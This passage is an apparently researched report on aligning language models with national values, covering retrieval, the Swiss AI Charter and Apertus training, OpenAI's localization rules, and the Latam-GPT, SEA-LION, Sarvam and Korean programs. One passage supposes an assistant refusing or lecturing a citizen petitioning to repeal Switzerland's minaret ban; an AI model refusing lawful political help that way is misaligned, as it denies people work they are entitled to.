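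All these results concern a model's predictions of what people think. Lee, Yi and colleagues argue in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* that multiple-choice tests in general measure a model's knowledge of values rather than its own orientation. In the inheritance example, an assistant with the register in its prompt can tell the daughter that custom gives the house to her youngest brother, then advise her to insist on an equal share. The retrieved passage has corrected the assistant's account of the custom without changing its recommendation. That advice might be right if national law entitles her to a share, but it didn't come from the archive.

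Researchers could test this by giving a model the same dilemmas with and without local passages, and scoring its descriptions of local opinion separately from its recommendations. None of the retrieval studies described here does so. Jeripity Venkata found that advice stayed more individualist than local opinion even though most users had stated their country, which suggests that local passages would change a model's recommendations less than its descriptions.

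Retrieval can change an assistant's behavior as well as supply knowledge. Web search unintentionally made Gemini readier to judge people by stereotypes. Retrieved passages can also contain advice. If the search for the daughter's question returned local elders' guidance that siblings should try mediation before going to court, the assistant might well recommend mediation. This would work only if someone had written the guidance down and the software found it for each relevant question. Guidance meant for every conversation would be more reliable in the system prompt, which doesn't depend on a search.

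## Written specifications of national values

A country that wants an AI model to follow certain values in every conversation can set them out in a written specification. A document of a few pages costs little to produce, and citizens can read it and object to it. Developers have published several such specifications, including one for a model that Switzerland pretrained itself. It is harder to establish whether they bring a model's behavior closer to the values of the people it serves.

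### From principles to training data

The quickest way to use a specification is to put it in the system prompt. It takes effect at once, but whoever runs the model can edit or delete it. Training makes the principles harder to remove. The best-known training method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed. In an invented example, a Swiss village is about to vote on wind turbines, and a resident asks an assistant how to vote:

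1. The developer writes a principle, such as "Present the arguments on both sides of a vote."
2. The model drafts an answer, which advises voting yes because wind power is clean.
3. Software shows the model its draft and the principle, and asks for criticism. The model replies that the draft takes a side and leaves out noise and the effect on the landscape.
4. The model rewrites the answer, and the new version becomes an SFT example.
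5. For preference optimization, a model reads two answers to the same question and picks the one that fits the principle better. Its choices replace judgments by people.

People write the principles, but a model applies them thousands of times, so the model's standard for a fair summary passes into the training data. Two countries could adopt the same sentence about neutrality and get different assistants if they used different models to apply it.

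### A domestically pretrained model with a charter

Apertus is a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe training the first two versions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. This is domestic pretraining by the strictest definition. But about 60% of the text was English, most of the corpus came from web crawls, and an appendix lists Swiss collections that the developers did not use. They controlled the corpus but did not try to use it to make the model Swiss. Instead, they wrote the Swiss AI Charter to specify the model's values and applied it in post-training.

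The charter is a little over two pages long and has eleven articles. Most would suit any country, since they call for accurate answers, refusal of dangerous requests and honesty about being an AI. The article on collective decisions is more recognisably Swiss because it favours local solutions, gradual change, and consensus over winner-take-all outcomes. Another article requires the model to avoid privileging one culture over another, so the charter is Swiss partly in its reluctance to impose a single view.

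Hernández-Cano and colleagues surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter, of whom about 88% passed an attention check. Each respondent read all eleven articles and said how far chatbots should follow them. Agreement, excluding neutral answers, ranged from 92.6% for the article on professional advice to 99.4% for those on response quality and sound reasoning. The developers conclude that the charter captures shared Swiss values.

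The survey shows only that few Swiss residents object to the charter. It had no comparison group abroad, and Americans or Indians might also approve of accurate chatbots. Respondents ranked sound reasoning first among the articles by a wide margin, and collective decision-making among the least important. They also did not have to choose between principles in a concrete case, where disagreement would be more likely.

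### How the charter entered training

The developers used the charter mainly in preference optimization. They first had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B identify controversial prompts, meaning those where people's answers depend on their ideology. Its labels matched human labels 73% of the time, though the human labelers agreed with one another in only 66% of paired comparisons. With some prompts added from other collections, this produced 72,698 controversial prompts, about 16% of the total. The charter was the standard for these, and a general-purpose scoring model handled the rest.

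Five Llama and Qwen models then answered the controversial prompts, some of them as invented characters or as a character based on the charter. The invented characters probably helped by making the answers differ in values. Apertus, which had already undergone SFT, wrote ten answers to each prompt. Given the charter, Qwen3-32B rated each answer from 1 to 9 and then compared the five best in pairs.

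The training method, quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), turns these ratings into ranks. An answer's rank R is the share of Apertus's own ten answers that scored no higher. Training then aims for:

new probability = old probability × e^(R/β) / Z

Here β limits how far the model moves from its starting point, as in RLHF, and Z is a constant. Suppose one answer has a rank of 0.9, another has a rank of 0.4, and β is 0.5. The training target multiplies the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's by e^((0.9 − 0.4)/0.5), or about 2.7. The developers also adjusted β for the length of the answer.

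The charter was a much smaller part of SFT, accounting for 226 of about four million examples. The same data included almost 299,000 examples from WildChat, the collection of conversations with OpenAI's models that made Llama more neutral on immigration. Apertus therefore learned from an American assistant's answers even though its pretraining was Swiss.

Apertus also learned to interpret the charter partly from an Alibaba model. The 2025 report names only Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as a judge of the answers, whereas Schlag (2026), who co-leads Apertus, says in *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* that several open-weight models judged them and that the developers used no direct human feedback. Schlag also argues that "whoever trains the model decides its values and refusals". Giving a judge the charter limits its freedom, but it must still interpret clauses such as "principled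 neutrality". An earlier Qwen model kept favouring China in international disputes after researchers told it to be neutral.

The developers checked the judge by having Qwen3-32B make good answers progressively worse, for example by adding wrong dates, typing errors and faulty logic, and seeing whether the ratings fell. This tests whether the judge can distinguish a careful answer from a careless one, but not whether it can distinguish a Swiss view of a dispute from a German or Chinese one.

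### What is known about the result

The survey measured approval of the charter's text, so it can't show that the trained model follows the charter. SwitzerlandQA, a test by the model's developers, measures knowledge of Swiss facts. It has 9,167 four-option questions in each of five languages, drawn from naturalisation exams and cantonal records. Before post-training, the smaller Apertus model scored 62.1% and the larger one 60.2%. These scores don't measure the charter's effect because the models were tested before the charter was used in their training.

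To measure cultural fit, researchers would need to compare Apertus's answers before and after charter training with the opinions of Swiss people, and preferably of people elsewhere. Version 1.5 came out in July 2026. The training stages listed in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) include charter alignment by self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) claims that the new version adheres more strongly to the charter but gives no figure. It also reports that the developers have renamed the document the Apertus Charter. The principles may therefore be less specifically Swiss than their first title implied, although a system prompt in LM Studio's *Apertus v1.5* still has a section headed "Swiss Context".

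Other countries now build on the model too. Singapore's SEA-LION project has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, according to Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* The ethicist Ning Wang warns in SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought* that the model may drift from Swiss values with each adaptation, though a Singaporean team presumably wants some drift. An adaptation inherits the charter training only if it starts from the finished assistant rather than the base model.

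### What OpenAI lets a country change

OpenAI offers governments a different arrangement, in which they adapt a foreign model within limits that the company sets. Its Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave, and the company trains them to follow it. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains how far a localized ChatGPT may depart from the standard one:

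- **Language and tone** may change, and the assistant may use local material. In a pilot for students in Estonia, OpenAI is adding the national curriculum and local approaches to teaching.
- **Facts** may not. Localization can't alter the substance of the facts presented or the balance between them.
- **Omissions required by law** are possible, but each affected reply must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. ChatGPT must also identify any information added.
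- **Red lines** apply everywhere. They forbid uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and eroding participation in civic life.

In the Korean example, writing "East Sea" would probably count as a change of language, but leaving Japan's position out of an answer about the dispute would change the balance of facts. Values are less clear, because OpenAI wants localized systems to reflect "cultural norms and values" but gives no example of a value that a government could change. For example, the rule about facts doesn't settle whether a localized ChatGPT should advise a grown daughter to live with her parents until she marries, because that is not a question of fact.

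OpenAI's promises about facts and omissions apply to products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Its red lines also cover what others build on its models. A ministry that built its own assistant on an OpenAI model might therefore have more freedom than one that commissioned a localized ChatGPT, but its citizens might have fewer guarantees.

In this account, the company reports no measurements of how localization affects cultural fit. The Estonian pilot concerns schoolwork, so even a good result would be better evidence about knowledge and teaching style than about values.

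The Model Spec is mainly the work of one American company, OpenAI. The company has consulted about 1,000 people in pilot studies, which it acknowledges do not yet reflect broad perspectives. But it has put the text in the public domain, so a country could rewrite it and train an open-weight model on its own version.

### A constitution from about 1,000 Americans

The public had a larger part in an experiment that Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes how they recruited about 1,000 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform for finding out what large groups think, to vote on proposed rules for a chatbot or add their own.

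*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) turned the rules with broad public support into a constitution and trained one model on it and a second on principles that Anthropic had written. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

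The two models were about equally good at language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The publicly guided model showed less social bias on a test covering nine characteristics, such as age and religion. On contentious subjects, it tended to recast the question in positive terms where the other model might refuse. However, the two models reflected similar political views on questions from American opinion polls, so replacing about half of the principles apparently changed how the model responded more than the political views it reflected.

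The experiment shows that members of the public can supply principles that a developer can use to train a model. It is weak evidence about national values, because all the participants were American and nobody trained a comparison model on rules from another country. Selecting rules with broad support also excludes those that divide the public, so the finished document gives the least guidance on the questions people most disagree about, such as abortion or the place of religion in schools.

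### Who decides what a nation's values are

Researchers wrote the Swiss charter, drawing on what they call the country's constitutional values, including neutrality, federalism and respect for cultural diversity. The Swiss constitution also bans building minarets, a measure that 57.5% of voters supported in a 2009 referendum, but the charter contains nothing similar. Leaving the ban out was a judgment by experts about which of the voters' decisions express the nation's values, even though few people would want a chatbot to promote it. The developers plan to open the charter to wider participation.

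Following the majority would remove that discretion but create a worse problem. If a Muslim in Bern asked for help with a petition to repeal the ban, an assistant that treated the referendum as a settled national value might refuse, or lecture the petitioner about integration. The earlier majority's victory would then make it harder for the petitioner to argue for changing the law.

An elected government has a better claim than a company to speak for a country, since voters can remove it and courts can overrule it. It already chooses the curriculum for state schools, so it seems reasonable for it to write the instructions for an AI tutor used in them. Its claim is weaker for an assistant that people use at home. China's content rules show how a government can present censorship as the protection of national values.

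Leaving the choice to each user avoids these dangers. OpenAI similarly says it does not train its models to accept or reject instructions based on its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But most users never write instructions about values, so they get the default, which surveys show leans toward rich Western countries. Someone has to choose that default, and the best argument for national settings is that a text a country has debated in public has more authority there than a tilt that nobody chose.

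Debate can also produce better answers than a questionnaire. In 2025 the EPFL AI Center ran a citizens' assembly on AI in French-speaking Switzerland, where a panel chosen to be varied met for four full days and drew up proposals for politicians. Panel members can hear from the people a proposed rule would harm before they vote on it. But a panel is small, and people who can spare four days may differ from the rest of the population.

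How much a national setting threatens minorities and free expression depends on what it changes. If it makes family duty more prominent in advice about marriage, a user who disagrees can ask for another view. That offers some protection, but a gay teenager who fears his parents may not know he can ask, or may take the first answer as the only one. If the setting removes information or refuses help with lawful political activity, asking again won't help, though under OpenAI's disclosure rule users at least learn that something is missing. National settings are therefore easier to defend when they change manner or default advice that users can override than when they change facts or restrict political speech.

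### The same choice in the selection of text

With domestic pretraining, somebody still has to choose the corpus, and each choice favours some people's writing over others'. Apertus's developers filtered out toxic text, which required them to decide what counts as toxic. They also removed pages whose owners had blocked AI crawlers, which Schlag puts at 8% of the English data and 4% of the non-English data. If newspapers block crawlers more often than campaign groups do, the model will learn more of its politics from campaigners.

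Minority languages require a similar decision. Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages, has about 60,000 speakers and six main written varieties. A corpus that follows the proportions of the web will contain very little Romansh. In post-training, the developers added about 46,000 Romansh examples covering all six varieties. Including only the standardised variety would have been a contested choice, and most citizens probably wouldn't have noticed it.

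Citizens can dispute a charter more easily than a training corpus. A Swiss voter can read the charter in one sitting and propose removing the clause that favours gradual change. Reading Apertus's 15 trillion training tokens at 250 words a minute, without a break, would take more than 80,000 years. Researchers can search the corpus for a newspaper or a political party's website, because the developers have released the data and the means to reconstruct it. But they can't easily predict how removing either source would change the model's advice.

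## What national programs chose, and what each route costs

Few governments have followed Switzerland in paying to train a large model from scratch. Latin America's joint program and Singapore's adapt foreign models. India's best-known developer also began by adapting foreign models but has since trained its own. South Korea funds only teams that train from scratch. All four programs cite culture as a reason for their work, but the tests published so far mostly measure knowledge and language.

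### Latin America's corpus and its American base

Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) leads Latam-GPT, which its promoters introduced in February 2026 as "the first model developed by and for Latin America". The model is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with further training. Levy Daniel points out that the launch barely mentioned this. She adds that the team collects training data through a chatbot, Copuchat, that runs on OpenAI's technology.

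The regional part of Latam-GPT is its training text, which Tech Policy Press reports comes from 2.6 million documents from 20 Latin American countries and Spain. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) mentions court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. The continued pretraining used about 300 billion tokens, according to *Latam GPT* (2026), slides by Florez, the project's head of pretraining.

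CENIA's director, Rodrigo Durán, told the news agency AP that some of this material had never been online and that it makes the model more accurate about the region. AP reports $550,000 in funding from CENIA's budget and the Development Bank of Latin America. Levy Daniel also lists the Inter-American Development Bank and Chile's science ministry as funders.

Durán's claim is about knowledge, and the available tests give it modest support. The developers released the model in June 2026 without benchmark scores, so an independent researcher, vgaraujov, tested it in *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn't)*. The Latam-GPT team created two of the tests, generating the CHOCLO questions from Wikidata and taking the Trueque questions from Latin American users' chats. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, all in Spanish.

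| Test | Latam-GPT 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO (104,847 questions) | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque (500 questions) | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX (academic subjects) | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |

vgaraujov credits the regional corpus with Latam-GPT's lead over the newer models on CHOCLO. But Llama also beat them without that corpus, so the regional training seems to explain only about 2 of the 8 points between Latam-GPT and Gemma. Llama's larger size may explain much of the rest. On Trueque, Latam-GPT's lead over Llama amounts to 13 questions, which could be chance, and Gemma did much better than either with less than half the parameters.

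The model also scored 16 points lower than Llama on academic subjects. Florez illustrates catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while learning new material, with a drop in accuracy from 73% to 63% on a similar test. The Llama in the table is Meta's finished assistant, so some of the differences may come from fine-tuning rather than the regional text.

*Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (Karmim, Pino and colleagues, 2026) also tests cultural knowledge, using over 23,000 questions written from Wikipedia articles on 20 Latin American countries. The paper does not yet include scores for Latam-GPT, but it does for PatagonIA, a model specialised in Chilean Spanish. PatagonIA answered 82.0% of the Spanish-language questions correctly, compared with 81.5% for GPT-4.1-mini and 83.9% for Mistral's medium-sized model. Like CHOCLO,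 this test covers facts but not values.

### Singapore's changing base models

SEA-LION started out closer to domestic pretraining. Elina Noor, writing in the Taipei Times, lists it among the Southeast Asian models pretrained from scratch. Later versions start from foreign models. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), version 3.5 used Llama and Google's Gemma 2, and version 4 used Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. Version 4.8, from September 2026, uses Nvidia's Nemotron 3.

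Noor describes the obstacles that led many developers in the region to adapt existing models, including too little annotated text, too little computing power and, in places, unreliable electricity. Lam makes the same case for SEA-LION's approach in Fulcrum and adds that adapting a model gives developers access to the latest features. These reasons don't explain why developers chose each base model. That choice can matter for culture, since a version of SEA-LION built on Qwen may inherit Chinese censorship. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI builds on SEA-LION, so it could inherit the same problem.

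The larger version 4.8 model has the best cultural results of any program described here, although AI Singapore ran the tests itself. Its cultural score was higher than that of Nvidia's model in all seven languages, by between 12 points (Thai) and 38 points (Burmese, in which Nvidia's model did no better than chance). The smaller model had mixed results, scoring 15 points higher than Nvidia's latest model of that size in Malay but 17 points lower in Thai.

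Most of these questions test knowledge of how cultural items relate to each other. The Filipino questions also test practice, because the model has to respond to everyday situations and another model grades whether the response is culturally appropriate. None of the questions compares the model's values with those of Southeast Asians.

Post-training could have worked against local values. The "stronger model" that graded SEA-LION's answers token by token was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, and this trained SEA-LION to produce the tokens Ultra would have produced. If Ultra's answers favor adult children moving out, SEA-LION's may too, despite the regional text in its training data.

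### India's move to training from scratch

Sarvam AI adapted its earlier model, Sarvam-M, from Mistral, and the Indian training produced no detectable gain in knowledge of Indian customs. In February 2026 the company launched two models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. It reports in *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* that it trained both from scratch in India, on 16 trillion and 12 trillion tokens respectively. Financial Express describes them as customised for Indian languages and "cultural nuances".

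*Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), an official document from the Press Information Bureau, puts the state's "financial and compute support" at 246.72 crore rupees (about 2.5 billion rupees, or roughly $27 million at 90 rupees to the dollar). Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* lists almost the same figure, but as the project's total cost, of which the subsidy covered 98.68 crore, or 40%. The government later offered to cover the full cost for developers of foundation models, which may be why the official document counts the whole sum as support.

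In Business Today's *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (2026), Sarvam's chief executive overstated the company's independence by saying it built everything "from scratch, with no data dependency". Nvidia says Sarvam used its Nemotron datasets, and Sarvam AI reports taking fine-tuning prompts from open datasets. For safety training, the company wrote examples of risks specific to India, but also followed an internal specification "inspired by public frontier model constitutions". Foreign ideas about good behavior therefore still influenced the later stages of training, even though Sarvam controlled pretraining.

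The company's main evidence of local fit is a language test. It translated 110 English prompts into 22 Indian languages and had Google's Gemini 3 compare the models' answers. The 105-billion-parameter model won about 90% of the comparisons. But 60 of the prompts concerned science, mathematics or coding, and Gemini scored the answers on fluency, correct script, usefulness and length. The company reports no test of Indian customs or values.

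Training from scratch let Sarvam design its own tokenizer, which needs fewer tokens for Indian languages than other open-source tokenizers do, especially for smaller languages such as Santali. This makes the model faster and cheaper to use in those languages. SEA-LION kept Nvidia's tokenizer, which needs more tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil, so the model is slower and more expensive to use in them.

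### South Korea's definition of "from scratch"

South Korea's national model contest aims to reduce cultural as well as technological dependence on foreign AI, according to Digital Today. The science ministry asked for a domestic model whose developer had done everything from design to pretraining, so a fine-tuned foreign model does not qualify.

Five teams started the contest in August 2025, and the ministry eliminates some of them roughly every six months. Benchmarks count for 40% of the score, expert review for 35% and user testing for 25%. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026), an analysis written for investors, puts the contest's total budget at about $350 million.

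In January 2026 the ministry disqualified Naver, whose model had passed the benchmark stage. Naver had used parameters from Alibaba's Qwen in its vision encoder, the component that turns images into numbers for the language model to process. The Asia Business Daily reports that teams may use open-source designs but must reset the parameters and retrain them on their own data. Naver replied that it had its own encoder and had made little use of Qwen's. It later accepted the decision, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

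Academics disagreed about the rule. Kyung-jeon Lee of Kyung Hee University told Digital Today that a country needs the right to modify and run a model independently, and that training from scratch shouldn't be the main test. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University thought the ruling was predictable because the government wants to use the models in critical infrastructure.

Both arguments concern control. A borrowed image encoder is unlikely to affect a model's advice on caring for elderly parents, so the rule that removed Naver has little to do with cultural fit. An earlier Naver model had done well on Korean exam questions.

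In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif Technologies, whose model had the best benchmark scores but ranked last with experts and users. Testers may have judged how well the models understood Korean life, but Kan and colleagues could not find out what tasks the testers used. The contest has therefore produced no public evidence that training from scratch made any of the models more Korean.

### The computing each route needs

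Developers estimate the computing for a training run with a simple rule:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, each parameter requires about two operations to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter during training. The table applies the rule to a model with 70 billion parameters, the size of Latam-GPT and the larger Apertus model. It assumes that each chip does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

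| Route | Tokens | Operations | Chip-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | 15 trillion | 6.3×10²⁴ | 4.4 million | $8.8 million |
| Continued pretraining | 300 billion | 1.3×10²³ | 87,500 | $175,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 million | 4.2×10¹⁹ | 29 | $58 |

Continued pretraining takes 2% of the computing needed to pretrain a model from scratch, and fine-tuning takes about 1/150,000. Both figures are so low because they leave out the original pretraining, which another company has already paid for.

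These figures cover one successful run at a good speed, and real projects often use more chip time. The larger SEA-LION model has 120 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token, and only those count toward the estimate. The rule gives about 1,700 chip-hours for its 33.5 billion tokens of continued pretraining, but AI Singapore used 32 chips for 187 hours, or about 6,000 chip-hours. That would still cost only about $12,000 at the assumed price.

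Florez's estimates make training from scratch look more affordable, at $1.2 million compared with $360,000 for continued pretraining. But he assumes a model trained from scratch would use 2 trillion tokens, less than a seventh of what Llama was trained on. He also expects 128 chips to finish the continued pretraining in six days, while at the speed assumed in the table they would take four weeks.

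Experiments and failed runs can use far more computing than the final run. According to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs*, Sarvam had access to 4,096 chips for six months, which is up to 18 million chip-hours. Its 30-billion-parameter model uses 2.4 billion parameters per token, so by the rule its pretraining needed only about 160,000 chip-hours. If Sarvam used its whole allocation, most of it must have gone to the larger model, experiments and other work.

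A country can train a capable model for much less than American companies spend. Kan and colleagues estimate that Motif spent about $15 million on computing for its latest model, including experiments, and they think every major country could afford that.

Much smaller communities can afford continued pretraining. *Latxa* (2024) describes models made by further training Llama 2 on 4.17 billion tokens of Basque. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on that text once would take about 1,200 chip-hours and cost about $2,400. The largest Latxa model beat GPT-4 Turbo on Basque proficiency and on questions about language and literature, but trailed it on most other tests.

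### The cost of people and text

The $58 for fine-tuning doesn't include the cost of writing the examples. At 500 tokens per example, 100 million tokens is 200,000 examples. Paying local people $15 an hour to write them, at 15 minutes per example, would cost $750,000, more than four times the computing bill for continued pretraining. A set of 5,000 examples, closer to the size that shifted models' values in experiments, would cost about $19,000 to write and less than $2 to train on.

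These wages and times are assumptions, and checking the examples would add to the cost. Karmim and colleagues describe annotation as costly and highly dependent on local context, and cite researchers who warn against outsourcing it to rich countries. Using a foreign model to write the examples costs much less, but the training data then includes that model's judgments.

Local text can cost more than computing. South Korea spent about $45 million on data in its contest's first round, according to Kan and colleagues, mostly to buy books, news articles and broadcasts from Korean companies. That is three times Motif's estimated computing bill. A country would have to pay for such text whether it trained a new model or continued training a foreign one, so including this expense narrows the relative gap in total cost between the two routes.

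Programs also have to pay for more training as models improve. Latam-GPT is built on a base model from 2024, and the newer Gemma 4 already beats it on Trueque. A team that adapts foreign models can train a better base model on its corpus, as SEA-LION's developers have done several times. vgaraujov suggests that the regional text may stay useful longer than the model trained on it, since others can use the text for retrieval or fine-tuning.

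### The cultural gains from each route

The table sets the main results of these programs beside those of the experiments on adapted models.

| Route | Cultural knowledge | Cultural values |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | Japanese models with more Japanese text knew more about Japan. India's Krutrim-2, apparently trained from scratch, only matched a smaller Llama on Indian customs. | Krutrim-2 leaned toward American opinion. |
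| Continued pretraining | Latam-GPT gained about 2 points on CHOCLO. The larger SEA-LION model gained 12 to 38 points, with post-training included. | Llama 2 matched survey answers slightly better after further training in six languages. |
| Fine-tuning | Preference pairs from native speakers raised scores by up to about 1 point out of 10. | Targeted pairs moved small models a long way on chosen issues. Training on survey answers reduced the range of opinions. |

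These results can't be used to calculate how much cultural fit a dollar buys, because the models, tests and languages all differ. The most expensive route, domestic pretraining, has the least evidence. Sarvam's new models and the Korean finalists are among the most advanced attempts at it, but the sources described here include no scores for the cultural knowledge or values of either.

Some of the missing evidence would cost little to collect. Researchers could test Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model, Sarvam-M and a current foreign model fine-tuned on examples written by Indians on the existing questions about Indian customs and opinion. The three would differ in size and post-training as well as pretraining, so the test couldn't isolate the effect of pretraining from scratch. But it would show whether the model that received the most public money fits Indian users better than the cheaper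 alternatives.
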